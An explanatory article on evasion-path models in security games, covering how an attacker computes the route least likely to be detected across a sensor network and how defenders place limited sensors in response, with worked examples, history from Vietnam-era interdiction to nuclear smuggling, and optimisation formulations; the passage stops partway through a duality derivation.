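# Evasion-Path Models in Security Games: How Attackers Choose Routes to Avoid Detection and How Defenders Respond

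## What is an evasion-path model?

An evasion-path model is a mathematical model of an attacker who tries to cross a territory undetected and a defender who tries to detect them. The attacker looks for the route from a starting point to a target that offers the best chance of arriving undetected. This route is often indirect. The defender anticipates the attacker's choice when deciding where to place a limited number of sensors, checkpoints or patrols. Researchers have used such models to study infiltrators in a guerrilla war, drug shipments through Latin America and the Caribbean, smuggled nuclear material, and terrorists travelling from the coast into a city.

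The subject belongs partly to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, and partly to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with the best use of scarce resources. Its terms still vary between papers, which may call the attacker an evader, infiltrator, intruder or smuggler, and the defender an interdictor or interceptor. "Interdiction" is the military word for hindering an opponent's use of a road or supply line.

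### The parts of the model

An evasion-path model represents the territory as a network of places (nodes), such as towns, junctions or border crossings, connected by one-way links (arcs). A route is a chain of arcs from the attacker's origin to the target. Terrain appears only through this network, so a mountain range becomes a pair of places with no arc between them, or with an arc that is hard to monitor.

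*New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (Towle and Luedtke, 2017) states the model compactly, with two probabilities for each arc where a sensor could go. The attacker passes arc $a$ undetected with probability $p_a$ if the arc has no sensor, and with a smaller probability $q_a$ if it has one. Even $p_a$ can be below 1, since an ordinary police car may catch the attacker where there is no sensor.

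*An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks* (Wollmer, 1968), a memorandum for the US Air Force's research programme at the RAND Corporation, calculates the chance of stopping an infiltrator at a junction by multiplying the probabilities of each step. Suppose the defender's force has a 0.8 chance of reaching the junction before the infiltrator, a 0.9 chance of detecting the infiltrator once both are there, and a 0.7 chance of winning the fight that follows. The chance of stopping the infiltrator there is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.504.

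If the outcome on one arc has no bearing on the outcome on the next, the chance of completing a whole route undetected, its escape probability, is the product of the chances along it. For a route $r$ and a set $X$ of arcs with sensors:

$$E(r, X) = \prod_{a \in r,\; a \notin X} p_a \;\times \prod_{a \in r,\; a \in X} q_a$$

If an attacker's chances of crossing two arcs undetected are 0.9 and 0.5, the route's escape probability is their product, 0.45, and its detection probability is 0.55. An extra arc can never raise the product, because no factor exceeds 1. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that an attacker never gains by going in a circle. The model can therefore ignore every route that visits the same place twice. It still has to include long detours, because three arcs with low detection risk can give a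 higher escape probability than one arc with high risk.

The defender has a limited budget. In the simplest case it is a number of sensors to place on arcs; in Towle and Luedtke's version each site has its own price and the total must stay within a limit. Lin and colleagues also cap the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the network and limit the sensor data to what the central computers can process. Often the defender does not know who is coming, so the model contains a list of scenarios, each an origin and a destination with a known probability, and the defender tries to do well on average across the list.

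### Who moves first, and who sees what

The same network and sensors can produce different games, depending on what each side knows when it chooses. Lin and colleagues study three. In the first, the attacker sees where the sensors are and then picks a route. In the second, the attacker knows only the probability that the defender will use each possible placement, and must pick a route without knowing which one is in use that day. In the third, both sides choose at the same time, and neither sees anything of the other's choice.

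Games in which one player commits and the other observes and responds are leader-follower games. Economists know them as Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that sets its output before its competitors do. Nearly all work on interdiction has this structure: according to *The All-Pairs Vitality-Maximization (VIMAX) Problem* (2023), a survey by Smith and Song shows that the assumptions common across the field make its problems a special case of leader-follower games. When the sensors are visible, the defender's task is

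$$\min_{X} \; \max_{r} \; E(r, X)$$

where $X$ ranges over the placements the budget allows. In words: for each affordable placement, find the attacker's best route, then choose the placement for which that best route is worst.

In its basic form the game is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. The attacker wants only to maximize the probability of escape, and the defender wants only to minimize it. Zero-sum games are much easier to solve than others but somewhat less realistic. A smuggler and the government that intercepts his shipment do not value the interception equally, so Lin and colleagues let the two sides attach different payoffs to the same target.

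A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with chosen probabilities. Wollmer's memorandum illustrates why a defender would want one. In its example, the infiltrator can bypass any single junction or road, and guarding the two ends of the network is useless. A force that always stands in the same place stops nobody, because the infiltrator learns where it is and goes around it. So the defender divides the force's time among several places. The infiltrator may learn the proportions, but does not know where the force will be on a given night. Fractions of a force also represent shares of time. If Wollmer's method assigns four and a quarter forces to a junction, the commander always keeps four there and adds a fifth a quarter of the time.

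In a zero-sum game, the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns the odds of each placement, as long as the actual placement stays secret. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* that the best odds to commit to publicly in such a game are also the best odds when both sides choose simultaneously. This can fail in games that are not zero-sum, and much of Lin and colleagues' analysis concerns when it still holds.

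### Neighbouring games

Evasion-path models resemble several older families of games, which differ mainly in who moves. In a search game, a searcher looks for someone hiding in an area, and the score is often the time the search takes. In a pursuit-evasion game, one side chases the other, sometimes in alternate turns on a network, as in the board game Scotland Yard. Jain and colleagues sort hunting games by who moves: both patroller and evader in infiltration games, only the patroller in search games (as they use the term), and only the evader in ambush games. The basic evasion-path model is most like an ambush game because the attacker travels and the sensors stay put, though some versions let patrols move as well.

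The closest relative of the evasion-path model in recent work is the standard security game, which *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys. The defender has too few guards to cover every target. The attacker observes how likely each target is to be guarded and then picks one, and the payoff depends only on which target the attacker picked and whether it was guarded. Los Angeles International Airport began using a program of this type in 2007 to randomise checkpoints on the roads leading in. These games do not include the attacker's route. Adding one changes the defender's problem, because a checkpoint on a bridge protects every target on the far side, while a guard at a building protects only that building. The checkpoint is worth little, however, if there is another bridge nearby.

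Letting the attacker choose a route also makes the game much larger. An attacker choosing among eight airport terminals has eight options. In a network of only 20 places with a road between every pair, Jain and colleagues count about two billion ways for a defender to place five checkpoints and roughly 6.6 billion billion routes for the attacker. Much of the technical literature exists because a table of every combination would be too large to write out.

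### From supply lines to city checkpoints

Evasion-path models grew out of a problem in air warfare. During the Vietnam War, American analysts studied how to choke an enemy's supply network with limited means. Thomas Mustin's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network* (1967), concerns a planner with few sorties who must decide which targets to hit and how often. *Optimal interdiction of a supply network* (McMasters and Mustin, 1970) gives a method for reducing the network's capacity as far as a fixed budget allows. *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network* (Ghare, Montgomery and Turner, 1971) is about a field commander who wants to minimise the war material reaching several battlefields. These papers focus on the quantity of supplies that gets through, and nobody in them is trying to hide.

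Wollmer, who had worked on the supply version, saw that it did not fit guerrilla war because infiltrators require so little that no amount of bombing could reduce a network's capacity below what they need. The 1968 memorandum therefore replaced the flow of goods with a single traveller who picks the path most likely to succeed, and its program computed where to station forces to intercept that traveller. This is already an evasion-path model in every respect that matters here. The program handled up to 300 arcs, 150 nodes and 25 forces. Its placements were optimal for one force and optimal or nearly optimal for several.

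In 1995 Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood published *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, in which one evader chooses a path at random and one inspector chooses an arc at random. They had in mind American and allied forces trying to intercept drugs, and the chemicals used to make them, on rivers, roads and air routes. They showed how to find the best probabilities for each player to use without listing every path.

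In the 2000s, Feng Pan, David Morton and others developed nuclear-smuggling models that returned to fixed sensors and added a smuggler whose origin and destination the defender can only estimate. Towle and Luedtke's paper is about solving these models faster.

Evasion-path models were next applied to cities. After the 2008 attacks, the Mumbai police began to schedule a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. In *Urban Security* (2010), Tsai, Yin and colleagues modelled the placement of such checkpoints as a leader-follower game and tested their method on part of the Mumbai road network. A year later, Jain and colleagues developed an exact method and used a map of southern Mumbai with 250 intersections and 600 streets. They placed the attackers' starting points along the coast and the targets at important economic and political centres, as in the 2008 attacks. Their game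 leaves out detection probabilities, because a checkpoint on the attacker's route always catches the attacker, and adds targets of different values. Jain and colleagues did not consider the method ready for police use.

Lin and colleagues' 2026 report on infrastructure networks combines imperfect sensors, targets of unequal value and all three rules of information.

### An example network

A very small network can show most of what these models do. The attacker starts at S and wants to reach the target T, either by a direct road or by one of two detours, through A or through B. The table gives the chance of passing each arc undetected.

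| Arc | No sensor | With a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| S to T (direct road) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| S to A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A to T | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| S to B | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| B to T | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the small network, a sensor halves the attacker's chance of getting past. Sensors this weak are not unusual in this literature. Towle and Luedtke use test problems from Pan and Morton that have 783 nodes, 2,586 arcs, 320 possible sensor sites and 456 scenarios. These problems come in three versions, in which sensors halve the chance of passing, cut it to a tenth, or stop every attacker. In the small network, the numbers in the table stay fixed, while the defender's budget and the attacker's information can vary.

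### Assumptions of the basic model

The basic model assumes an attacker who knows where the sensors are, or at least the probability of each placement, and knows the probability of detection on every arc. This attacker combines the probabilities correctly and cares only about avoiding detection, not about distance, fuel or fatigue. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) objects that real evaders probably know far less than this. The assumption is still useful because, for any given set of sensors, a less capable attacker can do no better than the best route, so the model gives an upper bound on the risk. But a sensor placement designed to lower that bound may work poorly against real evaders if they mostly take the obvious road.

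The product formula requires detections to be independent, so that being missed on one arc does not change the chance of being missed on the next. Towle and Luedtke assume this. Lin and colleagues assume it only for a given sensor placement, because if the defender chooses the placement at random and keeps it secret, an attacker who finds the first road unguarded learns something about where the sensors are. Wollmer acknowledged that independence was not strictly true but showed that assuming it did no harm with a single intercepting force, because under the best plan each of the infiltrator's best routes crosses only one place where the force might be.

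The basic model treats the arc probabilities as correct and as common knowledge between the two sides. An error in one arc's probability in the table above would change the escape probability of every route that uses that arc, and could change which route is best.

Finally, an evasion-path model treats detection as failure for the attacker. Washburn and Wood, Towle and Luedtke, and Lin and colleagues all model only detection, so an alarm anywhere on the route counts as a defeat, whether or not anyone arrives in time to make an arrest. Wollmer's 0.504, by contrast, was the probability of stopping the infiltrator and took the fight into account.

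## How does an attacker find the route least likely to be detected?

With no sensors in place, the attacker has three routes from S to T in the example network. The direct road has an escape probability of 0.60, the detour through B has 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the detour through A has 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The best route is the one through A, even though the arc from S to B is the safest in the network.

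Listing the routes works here because there are only three, but even Jain and colleagues' network of 20 places had billions of billions of routes. For larger networks, a logarithm turns the attacker's problem into one like finding the shortest way between two points on a road map, which computers do very quickly.

### From products to sums

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so reversing the sign gives every arc a positive length:

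$$\ell_a = -\ln p_a$$

The sum of these lengths along a route is minus the logarithm of the route's escape probability. A smaller sum means a larger probability, so the shortest route under these lengths is exactly the one least likely to be detected.

| Arc | Chance of passing undetected | Length |
|---|---|---|
| S to T | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| S to A | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| A to T | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| S to B | 0.95 | 0.051 |
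| B to T | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The route through A has length 0.211 (the unrounded lengths add up to slightly more than 0.210), the route through B 0.274 and the direct road 0.511. Raising $e$ to the negative of a route's length gives the probability of evading detection on it, which for the route through A is $e^{-0.211} \approx 0.81$.

An arc with no risk of detection has length zero, and an arc on which detection is certain has infinite length. For small risks, the length is close to the detection probability (0.051 for a 5 per cent risk), but it grows faster as the risk rises. A sensor that halves the chance of passing undetected adds 0.693 to the length of any arc, and one that cuts the chance to a tenth adds 2.303.

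Some planners attach the risk to places instead of arcs. *APULSE* (2025), an algorithm for routing unmanned ground vehicles, gives each place a risk value that combines known enemy positions, sensor ranges and terrain cover, then converts that value to a length with the same logarithm. Assigning each place's length to every arc that enters it turns this version into the arc-based one above.

### Dijkstra's algorithm on the example network

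The standard way to find a shortest route is the algorithm Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It records the length of the shortest route found so far to each place and finalizes these lengths one at a time, starting with the nearest place.

The algorithm starts at S, with length zero. The direct lengths from S are 0.051 to B, 0.105 to A and 0.511 to T. B is nearest, so the algorithm settles B first. Going from B to T gives a total of 0.051 + 0.223 = 0.274, which is less than 0.511, so it becomes T's new length. A is now the nearest unsettled place, at 0.105. Going from A to T gives a total of 0.211, which replaces 0.274. Only T remains, so the algorithm settles it at 0.211. T's final length came through A, which was reached directly from S, so the route is S to A to T.

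An attacker who took the safest arc at each junction would go to B and end with 0.76. Dijkstra's algorithm avoids this mistake because it keeps A's value and checks the routes through A before settling on a path.

Once the algorithm settles a place, its distance from S is final, because no probability exceeds 1 and so no length is negative. When the algorithm settles B at 0.051, any other way to B would have to pass through A or T first, and those are already farther from S than B is. For the same reason, looping back to the same place never shortens the route while the probabilities stay fixed. If a sensor rotates or a patrol moves on, circling for a while can lower the chance of detection.

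A single run of the algorithm examines each arc at most once. Network size is therefore hardly an obstacle for the attacker, but it is a serious one for the defender, who must compare many sensor placements.

A larger example shows how much this calculation helps the attacker. *Allocating interdiction effort to catch a smuggler*, a worked example in the documentation of CVXPY, a free optimisation program, sends a smuggler between opposite corners of a slightly irregular 10 × 10 grid. Each arc has a random length between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The best route has a total length of 5.06 and an escape probability of 0.63 per cent, or about 1 in 160. A smuggler who ignored the risks and took the fewest arcs would cross about 18 of them, for a typical total length of 9 and an escape probability of about 1 in 8,000.

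CVXPY solves the smuggler's problem both with Dijkstra's algorithm and as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which every formula is a weighted sum. The linear program lets the smuggler split into fractions that flow through the network, as long as whatever enters a junction also leaves it. Splitting gains nothing because no fraction can do better than the best single route, so both methods give the same answer. The linear program is slower for this job, but a defender can build it into a larger problem that also chooses the defences.

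### Open ground

A person crossing a desert or an aircraft crossing a coastline has no roads to choose from. To extend the model, picture a sensor that looks for the attacker at regular intervals. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, writes the chance of detection at look number $i$, given that all earlier looks failed, as $g_i$. The chance of getting through $n$ looks undetected is then a product, as it was for arcs:

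$$(1-g_1)(1-g_2)\cdots(1-g_n)$$

If the looks become shorter and more frequent, the sensor has a detection intensity $\gamma(t)$, the chance of detection per unit of time at moment $t$, and the product becomes

$$\text{escape probability} = e^{-E}, \qquad E = \int \gamma(t)\,dt$$

The exposure of the path, $E$, is the detection intensity summed over the whole journey. If the intensity is 1 per cent per second and the crossing takes 100 seconds, the exposure is 1 and the attacker escapes detection with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

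Exposure plays the role that length played in the network, and it adds up over successive stretches. A stretch with exposure 0.211 is exactly as risky as the route through A. Forrest calls exposure the "sighting potential" and also sums it over segments of a track. The product is exact because each $g_i$ already takes the earlier failures into account. The modeller's later assumption that the intensity depends only on where the attacker is can fail, because it ignores any common cause, such as a broken sensor, that would make several looks fail together.

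Take a single sensor whose intensity falls with the square of the distance, $k/d^2$, where $k$ measures the sensor's strength. The attacker walks past in a long straight line at speed $v$, and the closest distance is $a$. At time $t$ after the closest point, the attacker has gone a distance $vt$ along the line, so $d^2 = a^2 + v^2t^2$ and

$$E = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{k}{a^2+v^2t^2}\,dt = \frac{\pi k}{av}$$

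If this exposure is 1, the attacker escapes with probability 0.37. Passing twice as far away halves the exposure to 0.5 and raises the escape probability to 0.61. Half the exposure builds up between $a$ before the closest point and $a$ after it. The formula implies that doubling the speed helps as much as doubling the distance, as long as moving faster does not make the attacker easier to detect.

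These numbers depend on the law chosen for the intensity. The best-known alternative comes from B. O. Koopman's work on search problems for the US Navy in the 1940s, and it describes an observer in a patrol aircraft looking for a ship's wake. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search*, the chance of noticing the wake at a glance is proportional to how large it looks. At long range, its apparent width is inversely proportional to the distance, and its apparent depth, seen at a slant, is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the intensity falls with the cube. The exposure of a straight pass then falls with the square of the closest distance. Doubling that distance cuts an exposure of 1 to 0.25 and raises the escape probability from 0.37 to 0.78. Planners had relied on this law for some fifty years, although, according to the same document, its assumptions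 do not fit the vast majority of searches.

Radar follows neither law closely. *ARGUS* (2025), a framework for planning the routes of military ground vehicles, notes that a radar's detection probability follows an S-shaped curve with range. It is high and nearly flat up close, then drops steeply, then levels off into a long tail. On such a curve, moving from very near the radar to fairly near barely reduces the attacker's risk, while a small detour across the steep part reduces it a great deal. A model with the wrong law can therefore choose the wrong detour. Detection can also depend on the attacker's heading. *Aircraft routing under the risk of detection* represents an aircraft as an elongated ellipsoid pointing along its flight path, so its visibility to radar varies along the route.

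### Turning open ground into a network

A formula gives the exposure along a straight line past one sensor. Exact solutions for the path of least exposure exist only for a single sensor, according to *A Semi-Lagrangian Approach for the Minimal Exposure Path Problem* (Alves Neto, da Silva Campos and Macharet, 2021). With several sensors, the usual method is to cover the area with a grid of points and join each point to its neighbours. The exposure of each link is roughly the average intensity at its two ends multiplied by the time it takes to travel. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the route through the grid with the least total exposure.

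*A discrete optimisation approach for target path planning whilst evading sensors* (Beasley, 2021) represents the terrain as a mesh of equilateral triangles, so that every move between neighbouring points takes the same time, and deletes the points that rivers or buildings make unreachable. Sensors can be placed anywhere, including between points. Beasley intends the model to give planners a few options to work out in detail, and does not expect such a model to find the precise path.

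A finer grid corrects only one of the two ways a grid distorts the ground. The other distortion remains because the grid limits the directions of travel. On a square grid where each point connects to four neighbours, a diagonal route becomes a staircase 1.41 times as long as the straight line, however small the steps. With six directions, as in Beasley's mesh, the shortest grid route is at most 15 per cent longer than the straight line, and with eight directions it is at most 8 per cent longer.

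The four-neighbour grid makes the attacker look easier to catch. If the ground has uniform intensity and a true diagonal crossing has exposure 1, the grid gives 1.41, and the calculated escape probability falls from 0.37 to 0.24. A defender usually wants the attacker's best route as an upper limit on the risk, so an underestimate of the escape probability defeats the purpose.

The other distortion comes from the spacing of the grid. Suppose the points are 100 metres apart and a sensor with a range of 30 metres stands halfway between two of them. Both ends of the link lie outside the sensor's range, so the link appears free of risk even though it passes directly over the sensor. A narrow safe gap between two sensors also disappears if no link passes through it. A finer grid solves this problem but takes more computing.

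Alves Neto and colleagues keep the points but do not restrict the path to the links between them. Their method computes the least exposure an attacker would incur in reaching the target from each point, and interpolates between points. The path can then move at any angle, following the direction that best reduces the remaining exposure. On published test problems, the method found paths with about 10 per cent less exposure than the best earlier method, in somewhat less time. One computation covers every starting point for the same target, which helps a defender who does not know where the attacker will set out.

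Storing the value $V$ at each point as $1-e^{-V}$ helps with computation because the infinite values inside obstacles become 1. If the intensity is a true detection rate, the stored number is the probability that the sensors detect an attacker who starts from that point and takes the best route.

### Minimal exposure and maximal breach

Research on sensor networks, which are large numbers of small wireless sensors scattered over an area, produced two standard ways of describing the attacker's best path. The first is the minimal exposure path, where exposure is the sensing intensity summed over the time the attacker spends on the path. *Exposure in wireless Ad-Hoc sensor networks* (Meguerdichian, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2001) introduced this measure. Alves Neto and colleagues later summed the intensity over distance instead, which removes speed from the problem but leaves the same path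 best if the speed is constant. They also distinguish models that add up the intensities of all the sensors at each point from models that count only the strongest. Adding up is correct when the sensors detect independently, and it gives the attacker a reason to avoid places that many sensors cover weakly.

*Worst and Best-Case Coverage in Sensor Networks* (Megerian, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2005) defines the breach of a path as the shortest distance between it and any sensor. The maximal breach path is the one with the largest breach, and it does not depend on how long the attacker takes to travel it.

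An attacker can find a maximal breach path using the Voronoi diagram of the sensors, which divides the area into one cell around each sensor. On the lines between cells, the two nearest sensors are equally far away. A path that leaves these lines enters a cell and comes closer to the sensor inside it, so at least one maximal breach path stays on the lines. This reduces the open area to a network, as a grid does, but without the grid's distortions.

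Megerian and colleagues label each line segment with its smallest distance from a sensor. They pick a threshold, drop every segment whose label is below it, and check whether the remaining segments still connect the start to the finish. They raise the threshold if a path remains and lower it otherwise. In their worked example, a path still exists at a threshold of 40, and the search ends at 57. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of sensors.

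The best route by exposure can differ from the best route by breach. Suppose an attacker can cross a mountain range by either of two valleys, each with one long straight road, and that the sensors in one valley cannot detect anyone in the other. Every sensor has the same intensity, $k/d^2$. The north road passes one sensor at a distance of 100 metres, for an exposure of 0.5. The south road passes three sensors, each at 150 metres. Each adds an exposure of 0.5 × 100/150, or one third, for a total of 1. The north road is therefore better by exposure, but the south road is better by breach because it stays farther from the sensors.

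| | Closest approach | Exposure | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North valley | 100 m | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| South valley | 150 m | 1.0 | 0.37 |

The minimal exposure path runs through the north valley and the maximal breach path through the south. The north valley is the better choice for these sensors, because the three weak chances of detection in the south add up to more than the one stronger chance in the north. If the sensors instead detected everything within 120 metres and nothing beyond, the attacker would certainly be detected in the north valley and would be safe in the south. Exposure is therefore the better measure for sensors that weaken gradually with distance, and breach is better for those with a sharp limit. Breach is especially useful when the attacker doesn't know the exact limit, because the path with the largest breach stays safe over the widest range of possible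 limits.

Breach is also a limited guide to behaviour because it counts only a path's closest approach to a sensor, so many paths tie for the maximum. In the worked example, a path that lingered for hours 58 units from a sensor would score the same as one that hurried past at that distance. The measure is better for evaluating a sensor field than for predicting an attacker's route.

### Sensors with different ranges

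Megerian and colleagues assume identical sensors and note that obstacles, weather and noise disrupt the relationship between distance and detection. If the sensors differ, the nearest may not be the most dangerous. An attacker is safe 100 metres from a sensor with a range of 50 metres, but not 150 metres from one with a range of 200. The exposure model easily accommodates different sensors, because each contributes its own intensity and the path depends only on the total at each point.

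A sensor with a sharp range limit covers a disc, and the discs may have different radii. If a path can avoid them all, the attacker takes it. If not, a natural substitute is the path that enters the fewest discs, counting each repeated entry. *Minimum Shared-Power Edge Cut* (Cabello, Jain and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sergey Bereg and David Kirkpatrick introduced this count, called "thickness", and that a shortest-path algorithm computes it. Each entry again adds the negative logarithm of the chance of escaping detection to the path's length. If every entry carries a 50 per cent chance of detection, each adds 0.693, and a path that must enter three discs escapes with probability 0.125. If the chance of detection varies between sensors, the added length varies too.

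It is harder to compute a related count, the smallest number of sensors the defender would have to lose before a clear path opened. Each disc counts only once, even if the path enters it several times. What entering a disc adds to the count therefore depends on where the path has already been, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm requires edge weights that don't depend on the earlier path.

Under Beasley's rule, an attacker counts as detected only if at least two sensors detect them, because it usually takes two to fix a position. The attacker can therefore cross areas covered by only one disc without counting as detected. Where two discs overlap and each sensor independently has a 0.5 chance of detecting the attacker at a given moment, the chance that both do is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for at least one.

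Cabello and colleagues measure how close a closed barrier of sensor discs is to letting someone through by its minimum shrinkage, the smallest total amount by which the radii must shrink before a clear path opens. The overlap between two discs is the sum of their radii minus the distance between their centres. Two sensors of radius 1 whose centres are 1.6 apart overlap by 0.4, so shrinking one by 0.4, or each by 0.2, opens a gap between them. A disc can overlap neighbours on both sides, and shrinking it once reduces both overlaps, so the total shrinkage needed is not simply the sum of the overlaps. In 2018 they could approximate the minimum as closely as desired but did not know whether an efficient exact method existed. *An Exact Polynomial-Time Algorithm for the Minimum Shared-Power Edge Cut Problem* (2026) provides one for barriers that cross a rectangle.

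## Where should sensors go if the attacker can see them?

An attacker who can see the sensors can find the best route past them with one run of Dijkstra's algorithm. The defender therefore has to judge each placement by the best route it leaves the attacker. In the example network, this takes only a few comparisons.

Without sensors, the attacker goes through A and escapes with probability 0.81. A sensor on either arc of that route cuts its escape probability to 0.405, but the attacker then goes through B and escapes with probability 0.76. A sensor anywhere else leaves the route through A at 0.81. One sensor can therefore lower the attacker's escape probability only to 0.76. The table gives the best placement for each number of sensors.

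| Sensors | Best placement | Through A | Through B | Direct road | Attacker's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 1 | one on the route through A | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 2 | one through A, one through B | 0.405 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | one on every route | 0.405 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.405 |
| 4 | a second through A | 0.203 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 5 | every arc | 0.203 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

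### Displacement

Displacement is the attacker's switch to another route after the defender guards the first. If the attacker kept using A, one sensor there would lower the escape probability by 0.405. Because the attacker can move to B, the sensor lowers it by only 0.05. In the model, the attacker always takes the best remaining route. Observation is needed to tell whether real evaders do the same.

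A better sensor on the route through A would not help, because even a perfect one leaves the attacker 0.76 through B. The value of guarding a route depends on how good the attacker's next-best route is, and a better sensor does not help until the defender has covered that route too.

The sensor on the route through A also never detects the attacker, but it is still useful because it pushes the attacker onto a slightly riskier road. A defender who judged sensors by the number of people they caught would remove it, and the attacker would go back to 0.81.

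### Why the gains can grow

The successive sensors in the table lower the escape probability by 0.05, 0.16, 0.195, 0.025 and 0.08. The second lowers it by about three times as much as the first, and the third lowers it by even more.

Along any single route, by contrast, sensors have diminishing returns. The first sensor on the route through A lowers that route's escape probability by 0.405 and the second by only 0.203, because it halves what the first one left. Towle and Luedtke prove that returns diminish on every route, but they point out that this does not guarantee diminishing returns on the best route, which is the one the attacker takes. As long as one route is unguarded, it limits what all the other sensors can achieve together. The third sensor helps most because it completes a cut, a set of arcs that every route from S to T must cross. The smallest cut in this network has three arcs.

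The most natural way to plan is to add sensors one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. If every sensor helped less as the defender added others, a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978 would guarantee such a plan at least 63 per cent of the greatest possible gain. This condition fails once attackers react to the sensors, but it holds for attackers who never change their routes, because the average escape probability is then a weighted sum over fixed routes, each with diminishing returns.

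It fails most clearly when two routes tie. If the route through B also had an escape probability of 0.81, no single sensor would reduce the attacker's best chance of escape, so the planner would have no reason to choose a useful arc over a useless one.

Placing sensors one at a time can work much worse than choosing their locations together. Suppose the defender has two perfect sensors and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of escape at any unguarded checkpoint. Four attackers in five can cross at either of two checkpoints, and the fifth can cross only at a third. A planner placing one sensor at a time starts with the third checkpoint, the only place where a single sensor helps, and lowers the average escape probability from 0.9 to 0.72. The second sensor then gains nothing wherever it goes. Guarding the first two checkpoints together would have lowered the average to 0.18. If only one attacker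 in a hundred used the third checkpoint, the planner would gain 0.009 out of a possible 0.891, so placing sensors one at a time cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible gain.

Johnson and Gutfraind (2011), in *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage*, model both evaders who change route to avoid sensors and evaders who do not. They find the best sensor placements for some special networks. For general networks, they prove that the problem is hard and study how closely fast methods can approximate the best placement. They also account for the inconvenience that checkpoints cause innocent travellers, which most of these models omit.

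### An attacker whose origin the defender does not know

The defender rarely knows where a smuggler will start. Morton, Pan and Saeger addressed this in *Models for Nuclear Smuggling Interdiction* (2007). The programme behind the work was the Second Line of Defense, in which the US Department of Energy and Russia's State Customs Committee cooperated to improve the detection of nuclear material at borders. *Stochastic network interdiction*, the dissertation in which the model took shape, sets out the order of events. The defender installs detectors within a budget. Chance then determines the smuggler's origin and destination. Finally the smuggler, who can see every detector and knows every detection probability, takes the route with the highest escape probability. (The same research also covers smugglers who know of only some of the detectors.)

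Each possible pair of origin and destination is a scenario. If scenario $k$ has probability $w_k$, origin $s_k$ and destination $t_k$, the defender's task is

$$\min_{X} \; \sum_k w_k \max_{r \text{ from } s_k \text{ to } t_k} E(r, X)$$

where $E(r,X)$ is again the escape probability of route $r$ with sensors at $X$.

In the example network, the two arcs of the route through A were equally good places for a single sensor. That changes if half the attackers start at S and the other half start at A, where the only road leads to T. With no sensors, the average escape probability is (0.81 + 0.90)/2, or 0.855. A sensor on the arc from S to A lowers the average to 0.83. A sensor on the arc from A to T lowers it to 0.605, because that sensor affects both kinds of attacker. When defenders don't know where an attacker will start, they do better to put sensors on arcs that attackers from many origins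 need.

A scenario can also include more than the smuggler's origin and destination. *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Nehme, 2009) includes the type and mass of the nuclear material and the thickness of its shielding, so the same detector may be more likely to catch one smuggler than another.

### Turning two problems into one

The defender's problem is awkward to solve because it contains the attacker's problem, and the two have opposing objectives. Optimisation software needs a single objective and a single list of constraints. Linear programming duality puts the problem in this form in four steps.

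With the sensors fixed, the attacker can be treated as one unit of flow entering the network at the origin. Each arc passes on only a fraction of the flow that enters it, $p_a$ without a sensor and $q_a$ with one. The most flow that can reach the target equals the escape probability on the best route, and a linear program can find it.

Second, replace this program by its dual. Every linear program has a companion that works from the other side: where the original maximises, the dual minimises, and the two reach the same value. The dual here has one variable $\pi_i$ for each place $i$, which measures how much of a unit of liquid at $i$ can still reach the target. In terms of the attacker, $\pi_i$ is the best chance of finishing undetected from $i$. At the target it equals 1. For every arc $a$ from $i$ to $j$ without a sensor,

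$$\pi_i \ge p_a \, \pi_j$$

because an attacker at $i$ can always cross to $j$ and continue from there. Numbers that satisfy all these inequalities can never be lower than the true best chances, so the smallest possible value of $\pi$ at the origin is the escape probability. In the example network, $\pi_A$ must be at least 0.9 and $\pi_B$ at least 0.8. At S the three arcs require at least 0.60, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The smallest number that meets all three requirements is 0.81.

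Third, because the defender wants to minimise the escape probability and the attacker's problem is now also a minimisation, one program can choose the sensors and the $\pi$ values together.

The fourth step removes a product. Let $x_a$ be 1 if arc $a$ has a sensor and 0 if not. The chance of crossing the arc is then $p_a - (p_a - q_a)x_a$, and multiplying it by $\pi_j$ multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program does not allow. Pan and Morton replaced the product with two linear inequalities:

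$$\pi_i \ge p_a \pi_j - (p_a - q_a)\,u_j\, x_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_i \ge q_a \pi_j$$

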